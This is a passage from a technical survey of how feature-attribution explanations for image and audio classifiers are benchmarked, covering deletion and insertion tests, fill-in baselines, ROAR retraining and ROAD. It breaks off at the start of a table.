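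The plain gradient scores the features 2 and 1, so it loses with zeros and wins with $(0,2.5)$. Another common method, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Its scores are 2 and 3, so it wins with zeros and loses with $(0,2.5)$. Both results are correct, because $x_2$ contributes 3 compared with a value of 0 and 0.5 compared with a value of 2.5.

For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and a fill-in $b$, removing feature $i$ lowers the output by

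$$w_i(x_i-b_i)$$

and the best deletion order sorts the features by this quantity. It is also exactly the score that integrated gradients gives each feature when its reference baseline is $b$. Integrated gradients therefore gets a perfect score on any linear model if its baseline matches the tester's fill-in.

Picard and colleagues state two general results for linear models. When zeros replace the removed features, the best methods are gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that keep it. All four methods rank features by $w_ix_i$, so the first result follows from the formula above. When uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to the removed features, they state that the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

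The noise result has the wrong sign. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature $i$ changes the output by $+w_i/2$ on average. In the example, the average output goes from 5 to 6 and then 6.5 if $x_1$ comes first, and from 5 to 5.5 and then 6.5 if $x_2$ comes first. Lower is better in a deletion test, so the best order starts with the smallest weight, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. The proof reuses the ordering from the zero case, where each removal lowers the output, but here each removal raises it. The best ranking still depends on the fill-in, so the broader conclusion holds. The result also doesn't apply to the paper's experiments, where the noise replaced the pixels instead of being added to them.

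### Why insertion rankings looked stable

On a linear model, the best order for insertion depends on the fill-in as much as the best order for deletion does. Something else must therefore explain why the insertion rankings for the ResNet-50 are stable.

Insertion starts from a canvas made entirely of fill-in. Picard and colleagues measured how far each image in the test was from the training data by comparing its representation inside the network with that of the nearest training image. The canvas starts far away, which is why so much of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images. They infer that methods score well on insertion mostly by bringing the image back towards the training data in as few steps as possible, and that the same methods tend to do this on any canvas. If they are right, a stable ranking is not evidence that the top method is faithful.

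The deletion curve starts from the intact photograph, where the class score is high, and then falls, so most of the area under it comes from early steps, when most of the image is still in place. This makes deletion less dependent on strange images, but it is useful only if the fill-in removes the information in the pixels it covers.

### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues measured how much information a fill-in removes by how far the network's logits fall as the fill-in replaces more of the image. The trade-off described earlier, between removing information and staying in distribution, is based on this measure.

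When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images consisting only of fill-in, it confidently predicted particular classes for most of them, including some that look empty to people. This is another case of missingness bias.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues object that it can put back the feature the test removed. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow. Because the husky and some snow remain in the image, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. In another of their examples, one explanation picked scattered pixels and another picked coherent regions, but the inpainted images showed much the same content, so the deletion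 scores would be about the same.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, judged inpainting more favourably. They removed random patches and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class, averaged over all amounts of removal. They consider a fill-in more reliable if this average is higher. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, consistently scored highest. Patches copied from random training photographs scored poorly even though each patch was natural, because they didn't fit the rest of the picture.

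This measure is flawed because a fill-in that put the original pixels back would get the best possible score without removing anything. High probabilities after removal can mean that the image still resembles the network's training images, or that the information is still there. Picard and colleagues would count the second case as a failure.

A separate comparison gives better support for inpainting. Blücher and colleagues found that inpainting a patch in a vision transformer's input had nearly the same effect as dropping the patch's token, both on the class probability and on the network's internal representation of the remaining patches. Dropping a token adds nothing to the image, which suggests that inpainting usually doesn't add much evidence of its own. But an average over photographs can hide cases like the husky, where the classifier relies on a background that is easy to reconstruct.

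The husky result is right or wrong depending on the question. "Almost nothing" is correct if someone wants to know what a patch of snow adds to the rest of the picture, but inpainting hides the answer if they want to know whether the classifier relies on snow. The same disagreement arises over conditional fill-in for tables.

#### An image that is blank to the network

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill-in for each model. They use feature visualisation, a technique that normally searches for an image that strongly activates some part of a network. Here they search for an image that activates nothing in the layer before the output:

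$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \bigl\|f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength $r$ and a position, or phase, $\varphi$. The search changes only the phases. It fixes the strengths at their average over the dataset, which keeps the image's overall texture similar to that of photographs. $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If the output of $f_\ell$ is zero, the last layer returns only its built-in constants.

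This fill-in removed more information than the fixed ones while staying closer to the training data. For a fully replaced image, this result partly follows from the construction, since an image with zero activations has uninformative logits, and its distance to the training data is at most the length of the shortest training representation. The construction doesn't guarantee anything about partly replaced images, which make up most of the deletion test. The search can also get stuck before it finds the best image.

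The blank images looked very different across the nine networks Picard and colleagues tried. A grey square may therefore remove information for one network but add information for another. But if every network has its own fill-in, deletion scores are harder to compare between networks.

### Features that equal the baseline

The fill-in is also a problem for integrated gradients, which multiplies each feature's accumulated gradient by $x_i-x'_i$, the feature's difference from its baseline value. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore scores zero, no matter how the model uses it. In the linear example, a baseline of $(0,3)$ gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although $x_2$ contributes 3 of the output's 5 points.

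Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the prediction "killer whale". They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although a reading of 0 would be fatal.

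The inventors of integrated gradients knew about this and considered it part of what a baseline means, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit. The difficulty is that black can mean "missing" or "black". Sturmfels and colleagues looked at several alternatives:

- The valid image furthest from the original has no pixels in common with it, but it is a kind of negative, so it still contains a lot of information about the original.
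- A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and so favours edges and fine texture.
- Random noise will match some pixels by chance, which leaves specks in the heatmap.
- An average over many baselines smooths out such accidents. Expected gradients does this with images from the training set.

In a linear model, averaging over baselines only moves the blind spot. The average score is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[x'_i])$, so a black pixel now gets credit, but a pixel of exactly average brightness gets none. In a nonlinear model, the contributions from darker and lighter baselines don't have to cancel, so a pixel of average brightness can still get credit.

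To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images that an Inception network had classified correctly. Baselines drawn from the training set or from uniform noise did best overall. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, but they didn't test this.

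### Matching the explanation to the test

Blücher and colleagues later ran this kind of experiment with Shapley values. They computed the values with four fill-ins and tested each set of values with the same four. In six of eight comparisons, the explanation that used the same fill-in as the test won. In the other two, it came second by a very small margin.

The advantage could be substantial. When the test filled gaps by extending the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill-in scored 0.47, while those computed with the mean colour scored 0.40. The best method that didn't use removal was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network's layers to the pixels. It scored 0.35. Matching the fill-in therefore raised the Shapley score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gap between the mismatched Shapley values and LRP. Blücher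 and colleagues note that even the mismatched values beat LRP, and take this as a sign that the fill-in doesn't dominate the test. That holds for this comparison, but a gap of 0.05 between two methods with different fill-ins would be hard to interpret, because the fill-ins alone could account for it.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues also tried to make the rankings less dependent on the fill-in. They scored six attribution methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet images, in 40 set-ups that varied the fill-in, the number of patches and the network. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most relevant patches first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first.

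They trace much of the disagreement to how harsh the fill-in is. Suppose a random ranking gives an average class probability of 0.2. Removing the most relevant patches first can then lower the average by at most 0.2, so good and bad methods end up close together. Removing the least relevant first can raise it by up to 0.8, which leaves much more room to tell them apart. With a gentle fill-in and a random average of 0.8, the opposite is true. Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, adds the two improvements:

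$$\mathrm{SRG} = (\mathrm{LIF}-\mathrm{random})+(\mathrm{random}-\mathrm{MIF}) = \mathrm{LIF}-\mathrm{MIF}$$

Here LIF is the average probability when the least influential patches are removed first, and MIF is the average when the most influential are removed first. The random average cancels out, and the largest possible gain is always 1. With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only seven different rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

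Picard and colleagues tried the measure with 12 attribution methods and ten fill-ins and found it as unstable as insertion and deletion. They think Blücher and colleagues got stable results because their fill-ins didn't remove enough information. The number of methods may also matter, since 12 methods can be ranked in far more orders than six, and two methods with similar scores can easily swap places.

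The linear example supports Picard and colleagues on the main point. With zeros as the fill-in, the output after one step is 2 if $x_2$ is removed first and 3 if $x_1$ is removed first. Gradient × input, which ranks $x_2$ first, scores $3-2=1$, while the plain gradient scores $-1$. With $(0,2.5)$ as the fill-in, the plain gradient scores $4.5-3=1.5$ and gradient × input scores $-1.5$. Subtracting the two curves cancels damage that the fill-in does to every ranking, but not an advantage that the fill-in gives to a particular method.

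### Other networks and datasets

Rankings also change when the fill-in stays the same. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight attribution methods on 26 combinations of dataset, convolutional network and removal order. Rankings were strongly correlated, defined as a rank correlation above 0.8, in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of 9 between removal orders. A fill-in based on noisy averages of neighbouring pixels, designed to make the two removal orders agree, also produced no strong correlations among four of the test cases. Rankings were consistent only between different stages of training the same network.

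Their solution, Meta-Rank, combines all 26 rankings. For each pair of methods, it converts the share of cases in which one beats the other to log odds, so a method that wins 75% of the time is ahead by $\log(0.75/0.25)=1.1$. It then scores the methods so that the differences between their scores fit these log odds.

Gradient × input came first on the resulting leaderboard, followed by integrated gradients, with the plain gradient fourth and LRP fifth. Blücher and colleagues had ranked the same four methods in exactly the opposite order, using the symmetric relevance gain:

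| Method | Meta-Rank score | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| LRP | −0.22 | 0.35 |

Duan and colleagues removed individual pixels, while the relevance gains in the table come from 25 large patches, each scored by the average of its pixels' scores. Positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged. When Blücher and colleagues used absolute values, the relevance gain of gradient × input rose from 0.05 to 0.19, so cancellation probably explains part of the reversal.

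Duan and colleagues hope that missingness bias will average out over many test cases. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from case to case, but it can't remove a bias that always favours the same method. Their leaderboard could have such a bias because it uses the same removal procedure throughout.

### Silence, hum and white noise

Sound has no neutral fill-in either. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers that sort sound clips into 527 classes using spectrograms, which record how strong each frequency is at each moment. When the researchers replaced the whole spectrogram with zeros, one classifier's top prediction was "silence", with 61% confidence. When they used each frequency's average strength over the clip, its top prediction was "mains hum" for 857 of 1,100 clips. With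 random noise, it was "white noise" for 969.

They then replaced random parts of each clip and tracked all 527 class scores. They drew a straight line from the scores for the fully replaced clip to those for the original, and split each change into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it. In an invented example with two classes, the scores are $(0,0)$ for the fully replaced clip, $(4,0)$ for the original and $(2,1.5)$ for a partly replaced clip. The partly replaced clip has moved 2 along the line and 1.5 perpendicular to it. The total distance is 2.5, so the perpendicular part is 60% of the total.

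The sideways part averaged between 41% and 77% of the total length, depending on the classifier and fill-in. Because these are shares of length, they don't add up to 100% with the part along the line, which is 80% in the example. Attribution methods usually track only one class score and miss most of this movement.

Some sideways movement would occur even with a perfect fill-in, because removing the drum from a clip of a dog and a drum should change the two class scores differently. But the main sideways direction was often similar whether a little or a lot of the clip was missing, and it was specific to the classifier and fill-in. This suggests that the fill-in causes part of the movement.

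Training a classifier on spectrograms with gaps helped mostly when the gaps were later filled the same way as in training. Two of the classifiers differed only in whether their training included spectrograms with bands set to zero. Including them roughly halved the variation in sideways movement when the gaps were filled with zeros, but made little difference with the other two fill-ins.

For some combinations, much of the sideways movement lay in a few directions, so subtracting it might be possible. García-Peguinho and colleagues note that the usual check on such a correction would be a fidelity test, whose result would again depend on the fill-in.

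### Training an explainer on the test score

If insertion and deletion measure fidelity, it makes sense to optimise them directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. They attach a second network to a classifier, which stays unchanged, and train it to score every pixel:

1. The second network scores the pixels of a training image.
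2. The procedure picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, and fills in the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
3. The classifier processes the altered image.
4. Training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original image.

Because $k$ ranges from one pixel to the whole image, this raises the entire insertion curve. Adding slight randomness to the ranking and replacing the cut-off with a smooth approximation make it possible to compute gradients.

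Møller and colleagues scored methods by the insertion area minus the deletion area on 1,000 ImageNet images. Ra-NEM did best on three of four classifiers. On a ResNet-50 it scored 0.607, compared with 0.568 for RISE. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532. Ra-NEM needs only one pass through each network, so it is also much faster than RISE.

They also tested three methods with different fill-ins on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network:

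| Fill-in used in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM scored highest with every fill-in, though its lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. It had trained on all three fill-ins, an advantage like the one matched Shapley values had. But a version trained only on noise still scored 0.465 in the standard test, which uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, so Ra-NEM didn't simply learn the quirks of one fill-in. A test with inpainting would be more demanding, since all three fill-ins in the table produce images unlike photographs.

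A high score shows that the ranking is good at raising and lowering the classifier's output under the test's fill-ins. It would also show fidelity if the output depended only on how much relevant information each altered image contained. The linear example shows that even a perfect score may not establish fidelity, because an explainer trained with zeros would rank $x_2$ first, one trained with $(0,2.5)$ would rank $x_1$ first, and each would score perfectly on its own test.

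Møller and colleagues also found that Ra-NEM changed the prediction by removing fewer pixels than RISE, but this test too filled the gaps with zeros. They found almost no correlation between Ra-NEM's heatmaps and those for a classifier with randomised weights, so the heatmaps do depend on the classifier. But they would also depend on it if they exploited its reaction to blank areas.

One of their pictures shows why the distinction matters. For a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM highlighted the shaft and the outline of the head. Møller and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But an outline on a blank canvas also looks like a drawing of a hammer, which the classifier may be recognising instead.

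## Retraining after removal: the ROAR benchmark

One way to stop grey pixels from confusing a network is to train it on images that contain them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test of attribution methods called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, it works as follows:

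1. Train a network, and use the attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are five networks, and average their accuracy.
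5. Do the same with the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels removed.

If the method found the pixels that matter, the new networks have little to learn from, so lower accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and a Sobel filter as controls. The Sobel filter ranks pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them. Neither control uses the trained network, so a good attribution method should beat both.

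### Random removal with and without retraining

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. After retraining on such images, it was 63.53%. The fall can be split in the same way as in the dog example:

$$76.68 - 0.5 = \underbrace{(76.68 - 63.53)}_{\text{lost information: }13.15} + \underbrace{(63.53 - 0.5)}_{\text{unfamiliar input: }63.03}$$

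The split is approximate. A network trained on scattered pixels may learn to use clues that the original network never used, so the 13 points measure the information a new network cannot recover, which may differ from what the original network lost. But the second part is so large that a deletion test at this removal rate must mostly measure how the original network reacts to grey pixels.

Retrained networks also did fairly well on the other two datasets, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). With a random 90% of pixels removed, accuracy fell from 84.54% to 68.37% on Food-101 and from 66.65% to 38.12% on Birdsnap.

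### Artificial data with four informative features

To check the benchmark against a known answer, Hooker and colleagues generated the 16-feature data that Madsen and colleagues later reused to test Recursive ROAR:

$$\mathbf x = \frac{\mathbf a z}{10} + \mathbf d\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & z > 0\\ 0 & z \le 0\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the signal that determines the label, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the features, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. All come from standard normal distributions. The vectors $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ stay fixed for the whole dataset. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf a$ are non-zero, so four features contain the signal and the other 12 contain only noise.

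They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the correct order, in random order, and in the worst possible order, with the 12 noise features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even in the worst order, so a deletion test would have given credit to a completely wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy for that same order stayed level until all 12 noise features were gone, at 75% removal, and then fell sharply.

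The fitted weights explain why removing pure noise hurts the original model. For these data, the best linear weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf a - \frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf d}{\|\mathbf d\|^2 + 1/100}\,\mathbf d$$

A noise feature has a zero in $\mathbf a$ but usually still gets some weight from the second term, because the model uses it to subtract the shared noise from the informative features.

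A smaller version with three features and no separate noise shows the effect:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

The same formula, without the 1/100, gives weights proportional to $(1, 0, -1)$. The model computes $x_1 - x_3 = z$ and is always right. If we replace $x_3$ with its mean of zero, the model computes $z + \eta$, which has the same sign as $z$ only 75% of the time. A retrained model can recover perfect accuracy by computing $2x_1 - x_2 = z$.

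In this example, the original model relies on $x_3$ as much as on $x_1$. Ranking $x_3$ first misidentifies which features contain the signal, but it is a reasonable description of what this model uses. The artificial test therefore shows that ROAR can identify features that predict the label, but not that it can identify the features a particular model relies on.

### Eighteen estimators on three datasets

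The main study used ResNet-50 networks and three basic attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Hooker and colleagues also applied each method to 15 noisy copies of the image and combined the results in three ways. SmoothGrad averages the scores, squared SmoothGrad squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

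In total they tested 18 estimators. With three datasets, five removal rates and a second version of the test that keeps the top pixels, this made 540 modified datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) after removing the top 90% of pixels, with the last two rows based on the plain gradient:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
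| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

All three basic methods did worse than both controls. They also did worse than the random ranking at lower removal rates, except that guided backpropagation was slightly better at 10%. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly when their top pixels were removed.

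Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the gradient alone. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90% of pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 65.02% accuracy, almost the 66.65% reached by training on complete images.

Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better, and they are closely related. If $g$ is a pixel's score on a noisy copy, then

$$\mathbb E[g^2] = \mathrm{Var}(g) + (\mathbb E[g])^2$$

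so the two methods give the same ranking when the average score is close to zero. Squaring the scores without averaging over noisy copies moved the basic methods from below the random ranking to slightly above it, which suggests that large negative scores also mark useful pixels. That accounts for only a small part of the gain. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest, but they noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

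*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) also found poor results for the basic methods, using three smaller image datasets. With 90% of pixels removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random on every dataset. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 97% after removal by integrated gradients and 79% after random removal.

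### Keeping the top pixels

The second version of the test, keep and retrain, keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues said it distinguished poorly between methods because most scored in a similar range. They suggested that it is easier to choose pixels worth keeping than to choose the ones whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

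Comparing the two tests on Birdsnap reveals something else. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the lowest-ranked 10%, so the results show how useful each end of a ranking is. The table gives accuracy (%), with SmoothGrad and VarGrad again based on the plain gradient:

| Ranking | Highest-ranked 10% kept | Lowest-ranked 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
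| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 |

For the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels were about equally useful, and both were much more useful than random pixels. These rankings were therefore more informative than a guess. Part of the accuracy may come from the pattern of grey pixels, which can reveal the class by itself.

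The two tests can also disagree about which method is best. On ImageNet, gradient-based VarGrad did best when the top 90% of pixels were removed but worst when only the top 10% were kept. In the second case, accuracy was 53.38%, compared with 63.60% when random pixels were kept.

Cai and colleagues dispute the verdict on keep-and-retrain. They argue that the removal test seemed to separate methods better because it compared methods that keep the sign of their scores with methods that discard it. In their experiments, which used only signed scores, keeping the top 10% separated the best and worst methods by 11 to 12 points on two of the datasets, while removing the top 90% separated them by 10 points on one and 5 on the other. But the removal test separated them more on the handwritten digits.

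They also point out that keep-and-retrain always ranked integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory. This is weaker evidence, since a benchmark is supposed to test such expectations.

### When two features carry the same information

Two features can substitute for each other, like "great" and "liked" in the film review. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both always equal the label, and a classifier uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first. But if we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new classifier uses $x_2$ instead and is still 100% accurate.

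A correct attribution can even do worse than a random one. Add a third feature, $x_3$, that is a coin flip, and let the classifier predict class 1 whenever $x_1 + 0.1x_3$ is above 0.5. It is always right, and the order of importance is $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$. Removing the top two features leaves $x_2$, so a retrained classifier is 100% accurate. Removing two features at random takes away both copies of the label in a third of the inputs. The retrained classifier can only guess on those, so its accuracy is

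$$\tfrac23 \times 100\% + \tfrac13 \times 50\% \approx 83\%$$

Lower is better, so the random ranking wins.

Hooker and colleagues knew that redundancy could hide a feature's importance. They recommended testing several removal rates and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which would show when the last copy was removed. This works if the ranking puts all the copies near the top. In the example, the unused copy comes last, so accuracy stays at 100% until no features are left.

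They also accepted that, for models that ignore some of their inputs, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. For such models they recommended recomputing the scores after each retraining, as Madsen and colleagues later did for text with Recursive ROAR. They considered this unnecessary for deep networks, where every feature can contribute to a prediction. But Cai and colleagues point out that a trained network may not use every relevant feature in proportion to its real importance. On one dataset of long medical records, Madsen and colleagues found gradient explanations better than random only when they recomputed the ranking after each round.

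Redundancy is probably common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The 63.53% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels is a sign of this redundancy.

### Testing a different model

As with Recursive ROAR, the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the results are still meaningful. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't, either the original network didn't use those pixels or other pixels carried the same information.

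The second case is a problem when someone wants to find faults in a model. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark. A correct explanation highlights the watermark. If we remove it from every photograph and retrain, the new network learns to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy then barely changes, so the explanation gets a poor score even though it revealed the fault.

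The first case is also unreliable, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution can get a better score after losing all its information about the model. The proof uses two independent coin flips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the label equal to $x_1$.

For example, suppose half of a group of models read $x_1$ and the other half have wrongly learned to read $x_2$. For the first half, correct attributions remove $x_1$, and the retrained models get 50% accuracy, which is chance. For the second half, they remove $x_2$, and the retrained models get 100%. The average is 75%. A method that always selects $x_1$, regardless of the model, gives 50% every time, so ROAR ranks it higher. That method identifies the feature that predicts the label, but its attributions are wrong for half of the models.

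ROAR also produces one result for a whole dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, notes that tests of this kind don't directly assess the original explanation for a specific input. A doctor can't use a ROAR score to check whether the heatmap for one scan is right.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

The random ranking may be too easy to beat because it removes isolated pixels. Song and colleagues compared it with another random control that removes a single rectangle from each image. Networks retrained on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, reached 61.95% accuracy when 90% of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but only 5.33% when the same share was removed as one rectangle.

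The rectangle contains no information about the network, but by ROAR's standard it is an excellent explanation. It scores well because a large block can hide the whole bird, while scattered gaps leave every part of the bird partly visible. VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation had the best score on Birdsnap, 5.20%. The scores come from different datasets, so they aren't directly comparable, but beating scattered random pixels by a wide margin doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

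Smooth heatmaps have a similar advantage. When Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Without blurring, a simple measure of map smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal rate.

They argue that blurring can't add information about the network because it uses only the map. This is true, but a blurred map could still match the important regions better, just as removing static from a recording can make it easier to understand without adding information. The blurring result alone therefore doesn't prove that ROAR is biased. The rectangles are stronger evidence because they contained no information about the network that could be cleaned up.

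An earlier study fits this pattern. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) found that gradients and integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR while Grad-CAM did well. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth because it computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network and enlarges it to the size of the image. Khakzar and colleagues suggested that removing pixels according to a grainy map leaves parts of each object visible, which the retrained network can use. A fairer control would remove random regions about as smooth as the ones the tested method removes.

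### The cost of retraining

The original study required training 2,700 networks, five for each of the 540 modified datasets. The explanations add more computation because ROAR requires them for the training images as well as the test images. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images, and integrated gradients with 25 steps on each of 15 noisy copies takes 375 gradient calculations per image, or about 500 million in total. Madsen and colleagues consider ROAR infeasible for methods as slow as exact SHAP.

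Most later users of ROAR have chosen smaller datasets. Khakzar and colleagues left out ImageNet because testing eight methods at five removal rates, with three repeats, required 120 trainings per dataset. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that testing one attribution method took 65 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 18 seconds for the same test without retraining.

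Cai and colleagues propose retraining only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this was 100 times faster than full retraining. It also partly addresses the objection that retraining tests a different model, because the earlier layers, which extract features from the image, stay the same. However, the new last layer can still learn to use features that the original one did not use.

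Researchers still use the full version. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, to support a new variant of integrated gradients. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30% for the new variant, lower than for any competing method. Given the results with rectangles and blurring, some of this difference could come from how smooth each method's maps were rather than from their fidelity.

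## Masks whose shape reveals the class: the ROAD benchmark

A network retrained on images with grey gaps can learn to classify them by the shape of the gaps. In 2022, Rong and colleagues showed that this leak strongly affects retraining scores. They described it with information theory, then designed a way to fill the gaps that makes the mask hard to detect. Their benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this method and doesn't retrain the network.

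### Information and accuracy

The entropy of a class label, $H(C)$, measures how uncertain the class is. With two equally likely classes it is 1 bit. The mutual information between an input $X$ and the class $C$ is the average amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(X;C) = H(C) - H(C\mid X)$$

With two classes, an input that determines the class carries 1 bit of information about it, and an unrelated input carries 0. The conditional mutual information, $I(X;C\mid M)$, is the information $X$ adds about $C$ when $M$ is already known.

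Rong and colleagues use mutual information as a stand-in for the accuracy of a retrained network, because more information nearly always allows higher accuracy. The two don't match exactly. For two equally likely classes, the best possible accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{1+I}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}(1-I)$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the inverse takes values from ½ to 1. Half a bit therefore allows anything from 75% to 89%. Accuracy is 75% if half of the inputs settle the class and the other half are useless, and 89% if every input points to the right class with 89% probability.

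### Feature information and mask information

Let $M$ be the mask and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. One can add up the information that $x'$ and $M$ jointly carry about the class by starting with either of them:

$$I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M) \;=\; I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x')$$

Rearranging gives the identity behind ROAD:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigating term}}$$

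The mitigating term is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the filled image shows exactly where the gaps are, this term is zero, and all of the mask's information about the class counts towards the outcome.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, with both equally likely. A correct explanation highlights the object, so removing the most relevant pixels covers the object's side. The other side is empty background and contains no information about the class, so a good benchmark should show that no information is left.

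With a grey fill-in, the grey area is on the object's side, so the mask information is 1 bit, the mitigating term is 0, and the outcome is at its maximum of 1 bit. A retrained network can reach 100% accuracy, and the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. If the fill-in blended in perfectly with the background, the mask would still add 1 bit to what the image shows, so the mitigating term would be 1 and the outcome would be $0+1-1=0$ bits, as it should be.

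The name "feature information" is slightly misleading. Suppose the background contains an arrow pointing at the object, and the fill-in hides the mask perfectly. A network can read the class from the arrow, so the outcome is 1 bit, and fairly so. But for someone who already knows the mask, the arrow adds nothing:

| Fill-in and background | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigating term | Outcome |
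|---|---|---|---|---|
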